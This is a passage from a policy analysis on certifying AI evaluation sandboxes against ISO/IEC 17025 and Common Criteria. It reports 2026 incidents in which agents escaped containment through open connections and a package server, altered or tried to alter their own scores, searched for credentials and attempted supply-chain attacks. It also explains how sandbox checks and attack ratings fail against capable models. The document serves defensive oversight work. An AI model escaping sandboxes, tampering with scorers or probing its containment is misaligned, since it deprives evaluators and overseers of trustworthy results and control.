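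| 7.5 Technical records | Record observations when they are made, keep enough detail to repeat the test, and retain the original of anything amended | Transcripts, the run manifest, and both versions of a corrected score |
| 7.7 Validity of results | Monitor results, for example with reference materials, repeat tests and blind samples, and compare them with other laboratories' results where possible | Submissions of known quality mixed in with real ones |
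| 7.11 Data | Validate information systems before use, and protect them against unauthorised access, tampering and loss | A scorer and a log that the agent can't change |

Clause 6.6 is the most relevant to the breaches in the environments that Irregular built for Anthropic. Under it, Anthropic would have had to tell Irregular that the machines must have no internet connection, and to confirm that they had none before using them. Accreditation would not have guaranteed that Anthropic did either, but an assessor could have asked for the record of the check and found that no check had been made.

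Clause 7.2 offers the best grounds for requiring resistance to tampering. It requires validation "as extensive as is necessary" for the intended use, and the usual techniques include systematically checking what may influence the result. In a biology laboratory, that might be the temperature of an incubator, while in the repair test it includes an agent trying to pass without repairing anything. One laboratory might validate its scorer on 200 honest submissions, and another might add 200 that its staff wrote to deceive the scorer. The second would know far more about its scorer, but both could plausibly claim to comply because the clause sets no minimum.

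Clause 7.4 protects the test item from the laboratory, for instance from a careless technician who contaminates a water sample. A model's weights need that protection too, but the clause doesn't require the laboratory to protect its equipment from the test item. That requirement has to come from clauses 6.3 and 7.11.

Blind samples, one of the techniques in clause 7.7, would be useful for transcript review. A supervisor could insert ten transcripts with known cheating into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers catch seven, the laboratory has a rough estimate of the detection rate, but only for the kinds of cheating the supervisor thought to include. Comparison with other laboratories is a weak check if they all rent the same environment.

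Clause 7.11 mentions tampering but doesn't specify who might do it or how skilled they might be. In a water laboratory, passwords, backups and a record of changes would probably satisfy an assessor. A note to the clause also lets laboratories treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated, provided they use it within its intended range. This is sensible for a spreadsheet, but less so for a logging program that a capable agent may spend a day trying to break.

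When work goes wrong, clause 7.10 of the standard requires a laboratory to assess how serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results, and to stop work and notify the customer where necessary. The laboratory decides in advance what level of risk justifies stopping. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that an alert about the package server did not require them to stop the evaluation. Clause 7.10 would have required OpenAI to have a procedure for that decision, but staff could have followed it and still reached the same decision.

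Under ISO/IEC 17025, a strict assessor would have several reasons to fail a laboratory whose agents can alter their own scores, but a lenient one would still have several ways to pass it. The standard doesn't define an attacker that the environment has to withstand.

### Common Criteria and attack potential

The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, are rules for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer of a product writes a security target, which sets out what the product protects, the threats it protects against, and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A laboratory, usually one accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, examines the design, tests the product, searches for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. A certification body reviews this work and issues the certificate.

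No product withstands an attacker with unlimited resources, so the evaluators rate how much each possible attack would demand. They award points for five factors and add them up. The general table in the accompanying methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, uses these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months |
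| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The total gives the attack potential the attack requires. The easiest attack the evaluators find determines what can be claimed for the product. The Common Criteria have five levels of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

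| Points for the easiest attack | Attack potential required | Attackers the product resists | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None rated | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Evaluators search for vulnerabilities more thoroughly at higher levels. At AVA_VAN.1 they look for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the product has them. At AVA_VAN.2 they also analyse the design themselves, and from AVA_VAN.3 they examine source code or its equivalent. At the top two levels they must search methodically.

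Suppose evaluators find a flaw in the package server that the repair agent uses. An expert (6 points) would need two weeks (2) to develop an attack, using network plans that the laboratory shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). The attack takes a few hours of access (1) and an ordinary computer (0). The total is 12, so the attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential. If this is the easiest attack, the environment can pass at AVA_VAN.2, and the flaw remains as a known residual vulnerability. At AVA_VAN.3, the environment fails until someone fixes the flaw.

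If the laboratory restricts the network plans to a handful of people, knowledge counts for 11 points instead of 3, the total rises to 20, and the same flawed server qualifies for AVA_VAN.4. The extra points are justified only if the attacker needs the plans, as a burglar would. An agent that can map the network from inside the sandbox doesn't need them, so the evaluators would have to award points for what the agent can't find out, however few people hold the plans.

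The points for time and expertise also assume a human attacker. If a model did the expert's two weeks of work in a day, the original total of 12 would fall to 10. If the evaluators then gave no points for expertise, because the system under test already has it, the total would drop to 4 and the environment would fail at every level. The table has no row for such an attacker, and a scheme for evaluation environments would have to decide how to score one.

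Unlike ISO/IEC 17025, Common Criteria evaluation lets two evaluators who disagree about an environment identify the specific points in dispute, and it holds both to the same threshold for failure. However, the certificate covers only one version in one configuration, and its assumptions may exclude the problem that later occurs. Certified products do sometimes turn out to be vulnerable. A scheme could combine the two standards by accrediting laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025 for a method that includes a search for vulnerabilities up to a stated attack potential.

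### What exists for AI evaluators

Demand for outside evaluators has grown faster than agreement on who qualifies as one. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and face potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

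The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of outside evaluators, has written a set of conditions called AEF-1. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of developers. The international network of government AI institutes has published guidance on automated tests. California has had a law on frontier AI since 2025, and legislators there and in Illinois have proposed rules on auditing.

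| Document | Who is assessed | Against what | Legal force | Tampering by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators, who fill in the checklist themselves | Conditions on access, independence and openness | None | Not among its main headings |
| AI Assurance Levels | AI developers | Their own claims and policies, regulations and best practice | None, a proposal | The levels measure how far auditors have to trust the company |
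| The network's guidance | Nobody | Recommended practice for automated tests | None | Recommends precautions against cheating, but leaves out sandbox configuration |
| California's 2025 act | AI developers | Duties to publish and to report | Binding, with fines | Makes some deception by a model reportable |
| California and Illinois bills of 2025 | Auditors in California, developers in Illinois | Registration rules, or the developer's own safety protocol | Only if enacted | No technical requirement for test environments |

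#### AEF-1

The full title of AEF-1 is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its first author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates version 1 to 4 December 2025.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to write AEF-1, has described how it applies the conditions. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters and tells readers if its access was inadequate. It refuses funding that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

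SecureBio also keeps a private set of tasks and compares each model's performance on them with its performance on the rest. A large gap would suggest that the other tasks had leaked. It plants distinctive strings in its tests so that it can find public copies, and gives developers only summary scores so that they can't train on particular tasks. SecureBio lists these precautions as additions to AEF-1, so a laboratory could presumably meet AEF-1 without them. They guard mainly against leaks and misuse by developers, and wouldn't stop an agent from rewriting its own score during the test.

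Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's independence checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. Scientific journals commonly ask about ties from the past few years, and *PNAS* uses 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, an evaluator in one assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer was "No".

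This is a gap in the checklist. But Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job discussions is a link to the assessment's own disclosures, so AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may have brought the discussions to light even though the specific question did not. Still, disclosure is a weaker remedy than removing the person from the evaluation.

Bak-Coleman's point about competitors is harder to answer, because AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a rival developer from doing so. The evaluator does have to disclose a rival's shareholding. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

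The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, whether or not that company made the model under test. It would also exclude evaluators that do other significant business with these companies. The letter is not binding, but adding its wording to AEF-1 could close the gap.

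The larger difference between AEF-1 and accreditation is that no outside assessor verifies the answers on an AEF-1 checklist. An accredited laboratory, however, need not be independent of the developer. ISO/IEC 17025 requires impartiality, but a company's in-house laboratory can qualify if it manages the risks to its impartiality. Accreditation and a completed AEF-1 checklist therefore address different concerns, and neither establishes that the sandbox would contain the system under test.

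#### The AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-1 with the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

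The assurance levels resemble those of the Common Criteria, but they rate how little the auditor has to take on trust from the company, rather than how capable an attacker the product can resist, as an attack-potential rating does. A model that falsifies its records can mislead an honest company and, through it, the auditor. Auditors at higher levels would have a better chance of noticing because they see more of the underlying evidence. But a high assurance level would be relevant to tampering by the model only if auditors also had to test for it.

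The proposal is stricter than AEF-1 about staff, calling for cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. It also calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Its accreditation programme would have tiers, as well as endorsements for specialities. An endorsement for the containment of agents that attack networks would be a natural addition.

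The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently rest on tests by the developers or by suppliers they choose. In the European Union, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report. An accreditation body could use such requirements to judge an evaluator's staff, but it would still need a method for judging the evaluator's sandbox.

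#### The network's guidance

In July 2026, the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have software grade the answers. It warns of the kinds of cheating that CAISI found and recommends cutting internet access where the test doesn't need it, sandboxing carefully, and scanning transcripts with language models whose verdicts people have checked on a sample.

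The instruction to "sandbox carefully" is hard to assess, and the guidance gives no further detail. It excludes tests of agents, including the configuration of their sandboxes, and refers readers to other documents for these, among them NIST's guidance on automated evaluation and a protocol by METR. The exclusion makes sense for a first document aimed at new evaluators, but tampering matters most in the excluded tests.

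The guidance is more specific about records. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model and of any model that grades it, including the version and settings details found in a run manifest. They should also label each log as a trial, a development run or a final run, which makes it harder to present a lucky trial as the result. The guidance includes no recommendation to protect the logs against alteration.

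The guidance advises evaluators to compare their scores with the developer's reported scores and investigate large differences, since a badly configured model may score too low. This advice needs care when models cheat, because an independent score can also be lower if the evaluator disqualified successes that came from cheating, as METR did with GPT-5.4. An evaluator who adjusted the set-up until the two scores agreed could end up counting cheating as success again.

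The guidance leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the French institute has suggested starting with the decision the result will inform. By that reasoning, a laboratory that tests hacking agents should spend on containment before buying more test questions.

#### State legislation

Legislators could require such practices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals on outside assessment in the United States.

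California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Tampering during an ordinary coding test could therefore be reportable, but most cheating on benchmarks would fall well below the risk threshold. The reporting duty applies only after an incident, and doesn't require anyone to build an environment that would reveal the deception.

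As introduced in 2025, California's Assembly Bill 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, and Illinois House Bill 3506 would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety protocols. A register would tell the public who the auditors are and make misconduct easier to pursue, but it would not test whether an auditor can run a secure evaluation. The Illinois audit would check developers only against their own protocols, so it would not cover tampering by the model if a developer's protocol doesn't mention it.

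## Why meeting a standard may not stop a capable system

Suppose that somebody sets up a scheme for evaluation environments, and that the laboratory behind the web-service repair test earns its certificate. A client will probably reason that the environment meets the standard, so the agent cannot have tampered with the result. That inference needs four premises:

1. The requirements cover the flaws that the system could use.
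2. The test item does not act against the laboratory.
3. The assessor can find whatever the system can find.
4. The assessor's incentives and suppliers are independent of whatever is under assessment.

If one premise fails, another can partly make up for it. A gap in the requirements does less harm if the test item never acts against the laboratory, because the test item would exploit the gap only by accident. If it does act against the laboratory, the requirements and the assessor have to be good enough to stop it.

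Singh and colleagues call it "over-claiming" to treat evidence from a bounded experiment as a guarantee. In their framework, evidence supports a claim only under stated assumptions about fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. A certificate is also bounded evidence, because it records what an assessor found in one configuration at one time.

The client's starting point also has to be true. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of defence contractors claimed to comply with NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information. Only 30 per cent passed a verified assessment. This gap is a good argument for accreditation, since an outside assessor can expose false claims of conformity. But the four premises matter even when a claim is true.

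### Flaws that the requirements leave out

In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University, Ca' Foscari University of Venice and the company Enigma Bridge discovered a flaw in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips had been producing weak encryption keys since at least 2012. Affected devices were certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and under the Common Criteria at EAL 5+, the fifth of seven assurance levels plus extra requirements.

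The keys were for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover those primes can compute the private key. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure that made them much easier to recover, so an attacker needed only the public key and never had to touch the chip. The flaw became known as *ROCA*, the title of the paper in which Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated that computing a private key would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

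Two obvious checklist items, a sound random number generator and a minimum key length, would have missed ROCA. The flaw did not depend on a faulty generator. The attack was practical against keys of 1,984 to 2,144 bits but not against keys of 1,300 bits, so a rule requiring at least 2,048 bits would have admitted breakable keys and excluded some that resisted this attack.

A similar flaw might escape the vulnerability search today. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) excludes weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm from that search, and evaluators check separately that the product implements the algorithm correctly. RSA itself was sound, and Infineon's code may have followed its design. If the weakness was in the design, comparing the two might have revealed nothing wrong. The 2022 edition is newer than the certificates,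 so it cannot explain why the original evaluators missed ROCA.

The best defence of those evaluators is that nobody knew about the flaw. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the security company RSA, describes it as subtle and only recently discovered. Nemec and colleagues found it by studying the statistical properties of a large number of keys, which is not a routine laboratory check. This fairly answers the charge of negligence, but it doesn't make the client's inference sound, because the keys were just as weak before anybody knew.

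Requirements for evaluation environments could also have gaps simply because the people writing them would borrow from another field. Help Net Security describes a George Mason University study of 292 American policy documents on critical infrastructure. Of the obligations to withstand an attack or failure, 87 per cent referred to outside technical standards for their content. Most of these references were to general IT catalogues, which omit the physical hazard analysis that infrastructure needs. A control from one field can even create a hazard in another. In 2023, for example, a rule that locks accounts after repeated wrong passwords kept operators out of building controls during emergencies. Similarly, OpenAI's package server meant that the agents did not need a direct internet connection, but they later escaped through it.

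A scheme could avoid such gaps by requiring an outcome, such as "the agent cannot reach the scorer's files by any path". This covers every flaw, including undiscovered ones. But it gives the assessor no list to work through, so the certificate's reliability depends on how thoroughly the assessor searches.

### A test item that acts against the laboratory

Laboratory standards developed around items such as water and concrete, which can be contaminated or dangerous but don't try to find the test answers. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, evaluators act as attackers. The table of attack-potential points has no row for motivation, so a product earns no points for being something people seem unlikely to attack.

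Motivation matters earlier, when the developer decides which threats to list in the security target. If a sandbox developer lists only outsiders and assumes that the code inside behaves well, the evaluators will test the sandbox against outsiders. A certificate under a standard designed for hostile attackers could still depend on the assumption that the system under test cooperates.

For many AI tests this assumption is harmless. A chatbot that answers multiple-choice questions without tools has no obvious way to reach the scorer. Agents may also be improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol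 received 73.

Halving the number of flags is real progress, but at a rate of 34 in 54,218, a campaign of 10,000 similar runs would still produce about six serious flags. A hacking test with the safety filters off might well produce more. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which an agent might use to get into a badly separated scorer. Socket reasonably concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but that this does not establish how it will behave elsewhere.

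A laboratory can avoid relying on the model's good behaviour by designing the environment as if the model were hostile. But then the assessor has to judge whether the design would stop an attacker as capable as the model.

### What the assessor can find

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which several models searched a staging copy of AISI's own research platform for weaknesses. The exercise assumed an attacker who started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought it "unlikely to surface in routine review". A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, although a more advanced one detected some of it.

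An assessor who visits for a few days does much of the work by routine review. A Common Criteria evaluation requires more, but at the lower levels, AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board assumes only the kind of knowledge found in security mailing lists and bulletins. It expects evaluators to search conference proceedings and university theses only from AVA_VAN.3 upward. A language model may well have learned from many of these sources during training, so it could know about published attacks that the evaluator wasn't required to look up.

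Evaluators also report only some of the unfixed flaws they find. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that includes the country's Common Criteria certification body, asks them to list flaws that require an attacker one category stronger than the level under test. An AVA_VAN.2 report therefore has to list flaws that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but not those that require a Moderate one. FMV explains that evaluators typically don't recognise flaws that require a much stronger attacker. If a report lists no such flaws, that doesn't give a client evidence that there are none.

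Any serious scheme should have assessors use the same models to search for weaknesses. AISI's exercise used less than £1,000 in tokens, and every model found something worth fixing. But experienced engineers had to separate real problems from false alarms, especially when the models only read source code. The search is also harder for the assessor, who wants to find every way to tamper, than for the agent, which needs only one.

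Laboratories also often test models before release, when an outside assessor has only older ones to try against the environment. The laboratory could let the new model attack a disposable copy of the environment, but only inside an outer barrier that the laboratory already trusts.

### What a careful review missed in Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built for hacking tests. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. AISI planted no route to the goal, which was administrative control of the research part of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

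AISI published the results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a router misconfiguration had given the Astra models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* explains that the models could reach protected internal services without breaking into the network's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review missed the error and that the NCSC's design review had found no complete path to the goal.

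Zero Energy was the target of the test, so breaking into it was not a containment breach. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the internet was off throughout. The error affected what the result meant. AISI had measured what the models could do once inside a network, not whether they could get in. It plans to test models starting both inside and outside the network in the next version.

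The NCSC may have been right about the design, since the error was in one router's settings. An architecture review does not reveal such an error unless somebody also compares the running machines with the plan. On this point, Zero Energy is better evidence that configurations should be checked than that models outperform human reviewers.

The router error explains only part of the result, because the models still had to get from internal access to administrative control. They formed and tested hypotheses, built their own tools, and found a route that AISI had neither planted nor known about. The network was easier to attack than it might have been, because it had no human defenders, one Windows credential protection was off, and the security updates dated from before September. Even so, an assessor who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol as the adversary would have recorded no successful attacks.

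### One attack, scored for a person and for a model

The attack-potential table roughly shows how faster attackers would affect a certificate. The following example rates a hypothetical product using the values in the Common Methodology. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024), the methodology's 2022 edition has the same content as the corresponding ISO/IEC standard.

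Suppose the easiest attack on a sandbox would take a human expert up to three months, including the time to discover the flaw. The attacker needs only public information and ordinary equipment, and has unlimited access. The time scores 10 points, the expertise 6 and everything else 0. The total of 16 means the attack requires Moderate potential, so the sandbox can pass at AVA_VAN.3. If a model with the same expertise does all the work in under a day, the time scores 0 and the total falls to 6. The attack then requires only Basic potential, and the sandbox fails at every level.

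| Time for the whole attack | Points for time | Total with 6 for an expert | Attack potential required | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three months | 10 | 16 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Up to two months | 7 | 13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Up to one month | 4 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 | 8 | Basic | None |
| Up to one day | 0 | 6 | Basic | None |

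The model would make the certificate worthless if it cut the work from three months to two weeks, a speed-up of about six times, even if it could not finish in a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which would earn 0 points for time, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, which would earn 1. Ratings can also fall without AI. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reports that, soon after ROCA was disclosed, researchers demonstrated a faster attack than people had first thought possible.

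Speed also affects defences that rely on a time limit. The Common Methodology gives the example of a key that changes every week, when an attack on it takes two weeks. Evaluators then treat the attack as impossible, whatever its other scores. A model that needs only a day for the attack could use the key for most of the week.

Points for equipment could overstate how hard an attack is for the system under test. The Common Methodology classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, worth 4 points, because an ordinary attacker would have to obtain them. By analogy, an evaluator might award 4 points for an attack that needs hundreds of agents, which would raise the total from 6 to 10 and let the sandbox pass at AVA_VAN.2. But in a large test campaign, the laboratory already supplies the agents and the computers.

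Evaluators may also give a higher rating to an attack that depends on luck. This makes sense for a burglar who can try only a few times. But an attack that works once in a thousand attempts can be expected to succeed about ten times if every agent in a 10,000-run campaign tries it.

Defenders of the method can point out that it already allows for this. The Maintenance Board describes the points as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the technology, with guidance from their oversight authority. A scheme could publish a table for automated attackers, with times based on the fastest known model.

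However, the evaluator can use such a table only if they know how capable the system under test is, and the laboratory is often running the test to find that out. AISI probably has as much experience measuring models' hacking ability as anyone, but its prediction for Zero Energy proved wrong within the year. A scheme could add a safety margin, but somebody would have to justify its size.

### Whom the assessor depends on

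Even a skilled assessor may have reasons to be lenient. Companies that want a certificate commonly choose and pay the assessor, who may hope for more work from them. FIOR, a British company that sells a gateway for controlling AI agents, sought an assessment to give customers an objective basis for judging the product. The security firm NCC Group examined 72 claims about the gateway, found none unmet, and had doubts in one area, accessibility, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. Nothing suggests that NCC Group was lenient, and 72 explicit claims are much better than a general assurance, but the result is not evidence about any claim that nobody thought to include.

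Suppliers can compromise an assessment's independence without acting in bad faith. Irregular, which built the environments involved in Anthropic's incidents, was assessing a new OpenAI model in September 2026 (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Continuing to use the company may be sensible, since few others have comparable experience and the incidents gave it good reason to check its network connections. But independence would be compromised if an assessor relied on Irregular's own account of whether an Irregular environment was offline.

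Assessors who use AI models to search for flaws in a test environment depend on the developers of those models. If an assessor searches with one developer's model and that developer's next model will be tested in the same environment, the two models may have the same blind spots. Using models from several developers, as well as human testers, would reduce this dependence.

Accreditation addresses incentives better than it does the other three premises. Its impartiality rules, separate decision-makers and threat of withdrawal were all developed for assessors with something to gain. Someone other than the supplier needs to check the supplier's work, but complete independence isn't necessary, and it isn't realistic in such a small field.

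### What each check would have caught

The three causes of the 2026 incidents are a test of how much each kind of check would have helped. The checklist used here is the interim guidance on agents that the NCSC issued in August, as summarised by Biometric Update. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions with short-lived credentials, network access denied by default, tamper-proof logs and a way to halt agents immediately. The configuration test used here includes probes from inside the sandbox.

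| Cause | Checklist | Configuration test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection open by mistake (Anthropic and Irregular) | Probably not, unless it demanded proof | Yes | Yes, at greater expense |
| Unknown flaw in a permitted service (OpenAI) | No, though it might have prompted questions about the server | No | Possibly, with enough time and skill |
| Internet access granted on purpose (AISI) | Yes, as an exception that somebody had to approve | No, because the settings matched the plan | Only if it included a rehearsal with simulated outsiders |

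These judgements are made with hindsight, and the checklist has an advantage because the NCSC wrote its guidance after the July incidents. It would still have worked poorly in Anthropic's case, because an honest member of staff at either company would have ticked "network access denied".

At OpenAI, neither the checklist nor the configuration test would have revealed the flaw in the package server. An adversarial test had a better chance of finding it, but a short one could easily have failed, since the agents took more than six weeks to gain administrator rights. Finding that flaw would not have been enough, because agents later reached the internet through a different one. Testers might have done more good by treating any gain of control over the server as a reason to redesign it than by repairing one flaw at a time.

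At AISI, a checklist would at least have required someone to explain why the agents had internet access, though an assessor might have accepted AISI's reasons. An ordinary escape test would have missed the danger, because the agents never needed to break out. AISI had published its search for flaws in its own platform on 7 July, less than three weeks before the incident, but the incident involved no such flaw. A rehearsal on a simulated internet, with fictional maintainers and companies, might have revealed how the agents would treat outsiders, but researchers ran such simulations only afterwards.

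### Sound configuration against growing capability

People who blame the breakouts on configuration have a strong case. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, sees them as evidence of flawed evaluations, not of rogue models. Four of the six main cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI described came from the same kind of open connection. If giving AISI's agents internet access also counts as configuration, the total rises to five. The NCSC also says that established security fundamentals remain essential. Its advice after Zero Energy was largely familiar, including fewer exposed systems, faster updates and continuous monitoring.

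In the remaining case, OpenAI's, a different configuration might also have prevented the incident. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages to an offline server before the test, which would have left the agents no route to the internet through it. But this defines "sound configuration" in hindsight as whatever would have worked. Before the incident, giving agents a shared package server but no direct internet connection would have looked sound to many assessors and would probably have passed a checklist.

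Capable models can find flaws in arrangements that previously looked sound. According to Irregular, Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. A service that was rightly approved in July might therefore have given the model under test in September a way out. Help Net Security reports that, after Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

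Greater capability undermines some requirements more than others. A rule such as "no known vulnerabilities in the package server" becomes weaker as soon as a model can find unknown ones. A rule that the sandbox has no package server, network card or shared storage does not depend on how good the model is at finding flaws in them. Evaluation environments can more easily adopt this second rule than ordinary companies, which cannot disconnect their customers and staff. The repair test can run under it if the laboratory installs everything the agent needs beforehand.

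Other tests need a live connection, a shared service or a person who reads the agent's messages. The assessor then has to judge whether the safeguards on that remaining route would withstand this particular system, and checking them against a fixed list of requirements cannot answer that. A certifier could reasonably limit the certificate to systems no more capable than the adversary used in the assessment, but would have to measure a system's capability to know whether the certificate covers it.

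## Keeping an accreditation valid as models and environments change

An assessor examines one configuration of an evaluation environment and tests it with the adversaries available at the time. Afterward, the configuration changes, and developers release models that are better at finding ways out of the environment. Either change can make a sound assessment wrong, even if everyone follows the rules.

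### How an environment drifts

Some drift comes from the laboratory's own work, as when engineers add a tool, move the scorer to another machine, or repair something in a hurry. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

An environment can also drift when nobody touches it. A server with no known vulnerabilities at the assessment may have several a month later because researchers have published them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise for which the company invented a target name, but its background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Even a name that is free today can become a real target if somebody registers it. Irregular therefore recommends reviewing and revalidating each evaluation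 before every run.

The wording of a task can also affect whether an agent reaches outside its sandbox. Anthropic's Siren method puts an agent in a deliberately flawed sandbox and leaves useful files or credentials outside as bait. Head Topics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that removing phrases about searching widely and about permissions made agents 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside, depending on the model. Adding "search thoroughly" to a prompt may therefore raise the risk of a breach, even though every machine still matches the assessed configuration.

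### How the next model changes the test

In a security overhaul after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its research environments and the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack what was left. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's engineers had good reason to be careful when they chose which services to keep.

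A newer model is not always more dangerous in practice. In the Siren tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent Claude models reached outside the test environment far less often than Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is encouraging, but Siren measures whether a model exploits known flaws, not whether it could find new ones. The models may also have recognised the flaws as bait.

### Visits every two years

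Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, an accreditation cycle can last up to five years and ends with a reassessment. On-site assessments within the cycle can be up to two years apart, though many accreditation bodies visit every year. An accreditation body can also carry out an extra assessment after a complaint or a significant change.

Between visits, the system depends on change control, which requires the laboratory to report significant changes to its ownership, key staff, premises, resources or anything else that could affect its competence. A new model changes the strength of the attacker that the environment has to withstand, but it might not count as a significant change. The laboratory could treat it as just another test item, the way a water laboratory treats a new sample.

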